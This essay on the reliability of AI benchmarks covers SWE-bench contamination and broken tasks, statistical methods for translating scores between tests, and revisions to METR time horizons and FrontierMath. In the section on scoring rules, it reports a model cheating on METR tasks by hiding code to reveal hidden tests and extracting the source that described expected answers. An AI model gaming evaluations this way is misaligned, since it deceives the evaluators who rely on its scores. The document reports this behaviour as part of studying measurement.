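GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. A model could do that if it remembered the answers. On one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the software version that had introduced a setting the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some original fixes or exact details of the tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone.

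OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. It had run the same memory check on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder leaks. No model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI called the benchmark imperfect but did not report an audit of its tasks.

That audit came later, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

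Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Some instructions left out requirements or misled models. These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, refer to the whole public set. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A forecaster can't correct a score simply by dividing it by 0.7. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, yet the record was 80.3%. Lenient tests explain part of the gap. For 9.4% of the tasks, that was the fault the engineers chose most often, which leaves about 25% with faults that could make a correct fix fail, and a ceiling of about 75%. Models must still have passed around 36 tasks that the engineers considered unfair. The models may have guessed the hidden requirements from the project's conventions, or found the answers, as Artificial Analysis had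 caught some models doing.

OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks because they rank its models against competitors'. The Decoder points out that a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better, which would give OpenAI a reason to want it dropped. But OpenAI also reported leaks in its own model and retracted its recommendation, neither of which flatters the company. It published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can compare with the public tasks, and Epoch, which doesn't develop AI models, also marks that benchmark as flawed. The evidence of serious faults seems strong, but the exact 30% figure deserves less confidence because OpenAI designed the filter, picked the reviewers and made the final estimate.

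In September 2026 Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, announced a cleaner second version of SWE-Bench Pro. It acknowledged that benchmarks built on public bug reports have "real limitations", but described these as a reason to keep improving SWE-Bench Pro instead of retiring it. That is a fair position for a benchmark's maintainers, but a question that had named "SWE-Bench Pro" as its substitute would now have to specify a version.

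### What would have caught the second failure

SWE-Bench Pro would have met most of the eight criteria. It tested coding on real software, and its makers had scored many leading models. Its top score was initially 23.3%, so it appeared to have plenty of headroom. It also had decent protection against leaks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page explains that the public tasks came from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and OpenAI's check for memorisation had fairly good results.

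OpenAI's leakage check tested what models remembered from training, but not whether they could find the answer in the commit history while working. Applying the leakage criterion more broadly would have caught this second problem, which led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

Of these requirements, only the outside audit would have caught the broken tasks. Deng and colleagues state that people verified all the tasks, and the conference summary adds that a professional engineer confirmed each problem was solvable. But the benchmark's makers ran these checks themselves, and such checks had already missed many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Three developers had reviewed every task there, and a single objection was enough to remove a task, yet OpenAI still found at least 82 faulty ones among the 500.

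Even a small audit in February would probably have been enough. If the 30% estimate is right, engineers checking 20 random tasks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least three broken ones. OpenAI needed several engineers per task to be confident about each verdict, but 20 tasks are far fewer than the 138 it had just paid people to review.

Other people did warn of problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation. On the same page, one person describes an outside audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That person had contacted the maintainers and received no reply. This evidence is informal and comes from one person, and the estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but even 15% would have justified a closer look.

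Both benchmarks took old changes to software and graded solutions with tests that programmers had written to check those particular changes. Such tests often reject other good solutions, as OpenAI had just found, so a substitute built the same way was likely to have the same fault, whatever its top score. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test AI.

### Three candidates compared

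Suppose someone writes a forecasting question about whether any model will score at least 85% within 12 months on RepairBench, an invented test of short software repairs. The best score is 78% when researchers discover that the answers have leaked. The writer has to choose among three invented substitutes.

| | LongPatch | Vault | FreshFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 700 large changes to public code | 60 repairs to companies' private code | 300 short repairs written for the test |
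| Overlap models | 25 | 6 | 12 |
| Best score today | 22% | 55% | 61% |
| Audit | By its maker only | By its maker only | Outsiders found 3 of 60 random tasks broken |
| Leakage | Answers are public | Everything is private | Answers are private |
| Harness | Public | Secret | Public, and a second group has reproduced a score |
| Operator | Sells training data to AI developers | Sells a coding agent | University group with two years' funding |
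| Highest RepairBench score among overlap models | 78% | 70% | 78% |

Vault has the best protection against leaks but fails most of the other criteria. The highest score among its six overlap models is 15 points below the threshold, and its operator competes with the companies it ranks. With only 60 tasks, a score of 66% has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck could easily decide a close result.

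LongPatch has the most overlap models and the most apparent headroom. If the best score rises by 1.4 logits in the year, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it will reach 53%. But LongPatch tests large changes, and no outsider has checked whether the low scores come from hard tasks or broken ones.

FreshFix is the closest match to RepairBench. The audit suggests that about 5% of its tasks are broken, so its ceiling is near 95%. Allowing for that ceiling, the same rate of progress would raise its best score from 61% to about 84%. If progress in logits is equally fast on both benchmarks, 85% on RepairBench corresponds to roughly 70% on FreshFix, well below the ceiling. The writer should choose FreshFix, though the new threshold is uncertain by a few points because only 12 models have been tested on both benchmarks.

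The choice depends on how long the question has left. If it had two years left and asked for the best score instead of a threshold, FreshFix would be at about 92% by then, with only 3 points left to gain. LongPatch would be at about 82% if its tasks were sound. If the writer was willing to ask about large changes instead of short repairs, it would be worth paying engineers to check 20 random LongPatch tasks and making LongPatch the first choice if they found no more than two broken.

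For the original one-year question, the rules could name FreshFix as the first substitute, with its current task set and harness and the new threshold. LongPatch could be the second, provided it passes the same 20-task check and the rules note that it measures a somewhat different skill. If both fail, a named adjudicator with no stake in the result would have two weeks from the second failure to announce a replacement.

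## Translating scores from an old test to a new one

Moving the RepairBench question to FreshFix meant changing its threshold from 85% to about 70%. The new threshold came from a link, a rule for translating scores on one test into scores on another. Schools and exam boards have needed such rules for about a century, and specialists in educational measurement have worked out when to trust them.

### Equating, concordance and prediction

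Equating adjusts for differences in difficulty between two forms of the same test. Kolen (1988) describes two test takers, where the one with the higher score may have taken an easier form. If the testing company has equated the forms successfully, the easier form can't explain the higher score. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls equating the strongest kind of link because a score from one form can replace a score from the other for any purpose.

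Concordance matches scores on two different tests with similar content and uses, such as the SAT and ACT, which US colleges use for admissions. The usual method pairs scores that have the same percentage of a group below them. If 80% of the group scores below 60 on one test and 80% scores below 35 on the other, then 60 corresponds to 35. Another group may produce a different match. The concordance between one version of the SAT and one version of the ACT differed for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score.

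Prediction gives the best guess of someone's score on one test from their score on another. The two tests don't have to measure the same thing, but a rule for predicting the second score from the first can't be reversed to predict the first from the second, and it applies only to people similar to those whose data produced it.

AI researchers sometimes use these words more loosely. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses "score equating" to mean fitting one rising curve to each benchmark, so that a single ability figure for each model gives its expected score on every benchmark. This method assumes that a model with a higher ability figure can be expected to do better on every benchmark, which is a much stronger assumption than exam boards make about different tests.

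### What equating requires

Moses lists six requirements for equating and notes that specialists treat them as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full.

| Requirement | Meaning | Can two AI benchmarks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Two editions built to one plan can, but separate benchmarks rarely do |
| Same conditions | Instructions, time and aids match | Yes, if one evaluator runs both with the same harness |
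| Equal and high reliability | Both scores are precise, and equally so | Only if both have plenty of sound questions |
| Symmetry | Translating a score there and back leaves it unchanged | Yes, with a suitable formula |
| Equity | No test taker has a reason to prefer either test | Rarely, because developers prepare for particular benchmarks |
| Same link in every population | Any group of test takers gives the same rule | Rarely, because developers' models have different strengths |

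*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* disputes one item on the list, treating equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. But equal reliability matters when scores are compared with a threshold. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report on whether US school tests could share one scale, repeats the old exam lore that anyone who expects to do poorly should choose the less reliable form, because luck has more influence there. A model that would solve exactly half of an endless supply of similar questions has about a 32% chance of scoring at least 55% on a 40-question test, but just over a 1% chance on a 500-question test.

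Equity fails whenever test takers can choose the test that suits them. California once considered letting school districts pick from a list of linked tests and giving money to schools that scored well. Many people feared that districts would choose whichever test best fitted their teaching, and the state eventually used a single test. AI developers already have this choice, since they decide which benchmark scores to publish.

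Only editions of the same benchmark can come close to meeting all six requirements. A forecaster who moves a question from one benchmark to another is therefore making a concordance or a prediction, and the result depends on which models' scores it is based on.

### What connects the two tests

The simplest way to link two tests is to give both to the same test takers. This works less well with people, because they get tired, learn from the first test or take the second one months later. A model with fixed weights has none of these problems, and an evaluator can run it on either test at any time, as long as its developer still offers it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts separate batches of questions on one scale by having every model answer every question. Karger and colleagues likewise run a standard group of models on each new set of ForecastBench questions so that they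 can compare results over time.

If no model has taken both tests, a common set of questions can link them. One group of models takes the old test, another takes the new one, and both groups answer the common questions. Scores on those questions show how much better one group is than the other, and any remaining difference between the groups' test scores reflects the difficulty of the tests. The common questions have to cover the same content as both tests.

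With AI benchmarks, the shared questions are old, so newer models may have seen them in training. Exam boards can usually avoid this problem by keeping questions secret. Leaked questions make the newer models look more able than they are, which makes the new test look harder than it is. If leaked answers add 0.5 logits to the newer models' results on the shared questions, the translated threshold will be about 0.5 logits too low.

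If no model took both tests and the tests share no questions, the scores alone aren't enough to translate between them. Suppose last year's leading models averaged 80% on the old test and this year's average 40% on the new one. In logits, those averages are 1.4 and −0.4. If the two groups are equally able, the new test is 1.8 logits harder, and a threshold of 90% on the old test becomes 60% on the new one. The scores fit equally well if this year's models are 1 logit better, but then the new test is 2.8 logits harder and the threshold becomes 36%.

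Someone who wants a translation anyway has to assume something about the two groups. One option is to assume that they are equally able and match their score distributions. The National Research Council classes this matching as the weakest form of linking, and equal ability is a poor assumption for AI models released a year apart. Another option is to assume that progress continued at its old rate while the tests changed. This gives a usable threshold, but nobody can then use the joined series to check whether progress sped up or slowed down at the switch, because the series was built by assuming that the rate stayed the same.

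### A worked translation

When the same models have taken both tests, the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assume leads to a simple rule. Their equation sets the logit of a score equal to α(C−D), for capability C, difficulty D and slope α. Writing it once for each test and eliminating C gives

new logit = (α_new/α_old) × old logit + α_new × (D_old − D_new).

In logits, the score on the new test is a straight-line function of the score on the old one. If both tests have the same slope, the line rises by 1 logit for every logit on the old test, so the new score is the old score plus a constant. The following example uses three invented models.

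| Model | Old score | Old logit | New score | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.0 | 12% | −2.0 |
| B | 73% | 1.0 | 27% | −1.0 |
| C | 88% | 2.0 | 50% | 0.0 |

The new logit is always the old one minus 2. A threshold of 90% on the old test is a logit of 2.2, which becomes 0.2 on the new test, or about 55%.

Real models don't fall exactly on a line. If the shift is wrong by 0.3 logits, the right threshold could be anywhere from 47% to 62%. If the best models gain 1 logit a year, that error moves the date when one of them crosses the threshold by nearly four months in either direction. This could easily change the result of a question that closes in six months.

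An error of 0.3 logits is quite likely with so few models. If the two tests have equal slopes and models typically fall 0.4 logits from the average relationship, the average shift from three models has a standard error of 0.23 logits. If the forecaster also has to estimate the slope from these three models, the standard error at the threshold is 0.41 logits, because the old threshold of 90% lies above all three old scores and the effect of a slope error grows with distance from those scores. The 95% interval for the new threshold then runs from 35% to 73%, which is too wide to be of much use.

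### Why the overlap is thin where it matters

Forecasters usually want a new test when the best models score close to the old test's ceiling, where scores are least informative about ability. The new test has to be much harder to leave room for progress, so weaker models, which the old test measured well, score close to zero on it. As a result, few models score in the range where both tests measure ability well.

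The table below shows how large this problem is. Each row uses the best-placed model, whose scores on the two tests are equally far from 50%, and assumes 500 questions on each test. The last column includes only the error from the limited number of questions.

| How much harder the new test is | 90% on the old test becomes | Scores of the best-placed model | Standard error of the link from that model |
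|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 55% | 73% and 27% | 0.14 logits |
| 4 logits | 14% | 88% and 12% | 0.20 logits |
| 6 logits | 2% | 95% and 5% | 0.30 logits |

A gap of 6 logits requires more than four times as many models as a gap of 2 for the same precision. Most models would score much lower on the new test than the best one. With the 6-logit gap, a model that scored 50% on the old test would solve about one of the 500 new questions, so whether it solved none, one or three would be mostly luck. The threshold on the new test would be about 11 questions out of 500.

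While a forecasting question about whether any model will reach a threshold is still open, no model has reached that score on the old test, so no overlap model can be at or above the threshold. The forecaster therefore always has to extend the line beyond the strongest model. Faulty test questions make this riskier because they create a ceiling on scores, which bends the line in the range where the forecaster is extending it.

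Scores near the bottom of the new test bias the translation as well as adding noise. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will set the translated threshold too low, and the question will resolve Yes too easily.

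The National Research Council describes the same weakness in a study that linked state educational tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US survey of what pupils know. The link estimated states' average scores reasonably well but was inaccurate at the top and bottom of the scale, with an error of about 0.3 standard deviations near the bottom.

Adding questions of intermediate difficulty helps translate scores between tests. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a fixed panel of models and keeps only questions that at least one of them answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. These questions measure a new model's ability poorly if the model is much stronger or weaker than the panel. The method then generates questions close to that model's limit and places them on the same scale.

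Forecasters who can't write new questions can use a third benchmark whose difficulty lies between the other two. Splitting a gap of 6 logits into two steps of 3, with one well-placed model for each step, lowers the standard error from 0.30 to 0.23 logits. The gain disappears if the middle benchmark measures something different, because each step also adds error from the models' particular strengths. Long chains of benchmarks are therefore risky. Moses notes that random errors build up as a testing programme equates each form to an earlier one, and that from 1994 to 2016 the SAT linked each new form to four old ones to limit this. Fitting many benchmarks at once extends this approach.

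### Two regressions, two thresholds

Even with plenty of overlap models, the threshold depends on how the forecaster draws the line. Ordinary regression of new scores on old ones finds the line that best predicts the new score. In logits, with r for the correlation between the two tests, the formula is

new = mean of new + r × (spread of new ÷ spread of old) × (old − mean of old).

If you regress old scores on new ones and then solve for the new score, you divide by the correlation r instead of multiplying by it. The symmetric method leaves r out and gives the two sets of scores the same mean and spread.

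Suppose the overlap models average 1 logit on the old test and −1 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 on both and a correlation of 0.8. The table translates a 90% threshold in each of the three ways and shows what share of models would pass each resulting threshold if models' logits follow a bell curve. On that assumption, about 12% of models would pass 90% on the old test.

| Method | New threshold | Share of models that pass |
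|---|---|---|
| Predict new from old | 49% | 17% |
| Match mean and spread | 55% | 12% |
| Predict old from new, then solve for new | 62% | 7% |

The first and last thresholds are 0.54 logits apart, or more than six months of progress at 1 logit a year. Both calculations are correct. Someone predicting the new score of a particular model that got 90% on the old test should expect 49%, because part of an unusually high score is luck or a strength that doesn't help on the new test. But a forecaster replacing a threshold wants one that is equally hard to pass, and of the three, only the 55% threshold keeps the share of passing models the same.

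The two regressions agree only if the correlation is perfect. One rule in educational measurement allows a concordance only if the tests correlate at 0.866 or higher. Moses explains that this is the correlation at which prediction by regression halves the uncertainty about a score, since the reduction is 1 − √(1−r²). Below that, the rule's proponents recommend predicting scores instead of matching distributions.

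Many pairs of AI benchmarks fail this test. Krakauer reports correlations from 0.42 to 0.96 among eight benchmarks, with an average of 0.82, at which regression removes about 43% of the uncertainty. These correlations are probably inflated because they mix weak old models with strong new ones. Among four models released since September 2024, the average correlation was only 0.43. Four models are too few to establish a decline, and saturation would also lower the correlation, but a forecaster should still calculate the correlation among recent models separately. When the correlation is low, matching mean and spread is still the fairer way to replace a threshold. But a low correlation can also mean that the tests measure different abilities, and no formula can correct for that.

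### Links that hold for some developers and not others

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that an equating should, by definition, be the same for every population, while a link between tests that don't qualify for equating may differ between populations. For AI benchmarks, the populations that matter most are the developers' model families.

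Ho and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models' actual scores with those their curves predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. A link from GeoBench to SWE-bench Verified based only on Gemini models would therefore predict scores that are too low for Claude.

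Suppose one developer trains its models heavily for the old test, which raises their scores there by 0.5 logits without helping on the new test. For other developers' models, the new logit is the old logit minus 2, as before, so 90% on the old test becomes 55% on the new one. For this developer's models, it is the old logit minus 2.5, so 90% becomes 42%. Testing more of the same developer's models won't remove the difference. The National Research Council similarly notes that if one state's curriculum favours a test, a link based on that state's pupils will be biased elsewhere, however many pupils take part.

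A single translation may not suit every developer's models, even when the two tests were written to the same plan. GSM1k was written to match GSM8K, for example, but only some model families did worse on it than on GSM8K.

Model families also differ in how well they answer particular questions within a single benchmark. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that some families answer better than others of the same general ability. They studied five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They then ranked the models again using only the half of the questions on which the families differed least, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same.

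Among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks. Random halves of the questions changed the order of only 11% to 25% of these pairs. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no extra effect. The overall rankings hardly moved, and no family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Close contests could still easily come out differently on a new benchmark, which is a good reason not to carry over a bet on which company will lead. The reordering matters much less for a bet on whether any model will pass a threshold.

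Links can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, pupils' scores improved somewhat more on the state's own test than on NAEP. The National Research Council explains that teachers gradually adapt their teaching to a test that has consequences, so the test gets easier for each new group of pupils while NAEP does not. AI developers have a similar incentive to train for whichever benchmark gets the most attention. Once attention moves to the new benchmark, scores on it will probably rise faster than the old link implies, and a translated threshold will become too easy to reach.

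A forecaster can check how much the translated threshold depends on each developer by refitting the link between the two tests without that developer's models. If leaving out one company moves the threshold from 55% to 45%, a single figure is misleading, and the question should either allow for that range or use a different substitute test.

### How well links have worked

The best-known test of this kind in AI is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, by following the original collection process as closely as possible. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old set came with slightly larger gains on the new one. So two tests built to the same plan differed considerably in difficulty, but one rule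 could translate scores between them for a wide range of models.

Different benchmarks are much harder to link. Ho and colleagues came closest to testing this directly for language models when they tried to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons from its own set of tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest.

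They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon that the line accounts for. The logit of a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, gave an R² of 0.75. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.866, which just meets the exam boards' rule and leaves half of the original uncertainty. Their combined measure of capability, which draws on many benchmarks, gave an R² of 0.85.

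Most single benchmarks did worse, or had too few models in common with METR's data. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with it, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high values are much easier to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, so the line predicted worse than assigning every model the average. The SWE-bench Verified result is surprising because METR's tasks also involve a lot of software work, and it suggests that similar subject matter doesn't guarantee a good link.

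Even these results may be too favourable for forecasting. Ho and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so most of them probably lay between weaker and stronger models used to fit the line. A forecaster has to translate scores for future models that are stronger than any in the data.

Virginia tried something closer to this in 1997, when it replaced one commercial school test with another. A sample of 596 pupils took both versions of the eighth-grade mathematics test, and their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.81. In some subjects, officials decided the contents differed too much for a meaningful link. In the others, they used the previous year's scores on the old test to predict the state's results on the new one. According to the National Research Council, the predictions were accurate for the state as a whole but varied substantially from district to district.

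That pattern is discouraging for questions about the best model, because they depend on a single extreme case rather than an average. But forecasters can run the same check by fitting the link on models released before a certain date, using it to predict later models' scores on the new benchmark, and measuring the error. If the predictions are off by 0.5 logits on average, a 55% threshold should have a range of at least 42% to 67%.

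## When a benchmark is revised under the same name

A forecaster who switches benchmarks knows that the scores need translating. That need is easier to miss when an operator changes the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule but keeps the name. Any of these changes can give the same model a different score, so a revised benchmark is a new measure, and its scores need translating too. Sometimes the two versions agree so closely that the translation hardly matters, but a forecaster can't know that until someone has run the same models on both.

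Several prominent measures changed in this way during 2026. The best documented is METR's time horizon.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR (2026) has had to correct the misreading that it is the length of time an AI can work alone.

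METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher usually estimates its length. The AI model then tries each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits an S-curve to the results:

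chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size.

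In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has none that it would expect this model to fail nearly every time.

This makes the horizon depend on results that seem to have little to do with long tasks. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

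### Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. That left 102 tasks unchanged from the old set, less than half of the new one. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

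METR estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Original horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
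| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision also changed the ratio between these models' horizons, so no single conversion factor fits them. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, but on the new ones it was only 1.5 times as long. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one would give 2.3, which is wrong for both versions.

METR ran some models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, which helps to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes with the new software, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes, then rose to 121. Some of this is chance, because the same model can do better or worse on a second run. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

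On the new tasks, the choice of harness made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes with Vivaria and 57 with Inspect, and o3 had 116 and 119. A forecaster could reasonably treat the two harnesses as equivalent for those models, but would not be justified in doing so without METR's comparison.

The revision also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. A doubling time about 20% shorter means about 26% more doublings per year, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress. At the new rate, horizons would grow 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, so a two-year forecast would be more than twice as high.

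The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both trends, so the unchanged figure is weaker evidence that the revision didn't affect the trend.

METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but that this is a weak test. The intervals show how much the estimates might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better and worth this "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That seems fair, but the doubling time changed by more than a fifth, which makes a substantial difference when extrapolating several years ahead.

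### A correction within the same version

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The calculation had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. The mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

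METR didn't give the corrected estimates a new version number, so "Time Horizon 1.1" can mean either the figures published in January or the corrected ones. A forecaster who cites it should add a date. Even METR's own pages mix versions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents version 1.1 as current, but its questions and answers give GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to the model's original horizon and more than an hour below the January figure.

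This correction was much easier to apply to the whole series than the new tasks were, because new tasks require new runs. METR could recalculate every model's horizon from results it already had, including the horizons of models that are no longer publicly available.

In its post, METR also tested ways of calculating horizons that it has not adopted. One gives every model the same slope, and it predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than any other method tested, including the current one. It would put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. METR could therefore make another defensible revision that lowers the best model's horizon by about 30% without running any new tasks.

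### The upper limit

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. Because the longest task takes 30 hours at most, the set can barely distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. By February 2026, METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

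With so few long tasks, small changes to the set can have large effects. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

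### One model with three horizons

The scoring rule can matter more than the tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

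| How METR scores a cheating attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, slightly below Opus 4.6's. A forecasting question about whether any model would pass 24 hours by July would have resolved No on this model under the standard rule and Yes under either of the other rules.

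The standard rule is the best of the three for continuing the series, since METR scored earlier models the same way. It may still underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust. It believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

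Keeping the scoring rule fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. If METR made the instructions clearer, a model might cheat less and get a longer horizon without becoming any more capable.

### The November update

In November 2026 METR revised its measurements again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

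Longer tasks raise the upper limit, but open-ended tasks may change what the benchmark measures. METR's earlier tasks had clear goals that a program could check. The update also included tasks in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. METR had already found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. If tasks like these count towards a model's horizon, the horizon could fall even as the model's coding improves. A forecast made in January about "METR's time horizon at the end of 2026" should therefore specify the version of the benchmark.

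The versions are easy to confuse. Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but METR's original estimate was about seven months. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time from Time Horizon 1.1.

### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath removed 7 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and corrected 12, which left 31 unchanged.

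GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the new version means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. The old version had 48 private problems. If Astra had solved the seven that Epoch later removed and lost no points to errors in the others, it would have scored 47 out of 48, or 98%, on the old version. If all the removed and corrected problems were private and Astra had failed every one, it would have scored 28 out of 48, or 58%. Its score would probably have been somewhere in between, because an error in a problem doesn't always cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

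Removing problems can raise a score even if the model solves nothing new. If a model solved 20 of the old private problems, and Epoch removed or corrected none of those 20, its score would rise from 42% to 49%. Corrections could add as many as 12 more correct answers. Part of any jump between an old record and a new one may therefore come from the revision.

The fairest comparison uses only the unchanged problems. At least 29 of them are private, and anyone with a record of which problems each model solved could recalculate old and new scores on that subset. The result would be rough, because with 29 problems a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the unchanged problems may be easier or harder than the rest. But unlike the overall percentages from the two versions, this comparison would show whether a new model solves problems that older ones could not, provided they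 ran with similar token budgets.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the Artificial Analysis index

A harness can change a model's score substantially even when the tasks stay the same. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's launch-day scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that preserves its reasoning. That 37-point difference is larger than Astra's lead of about 33 points over the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, on the standard harness.

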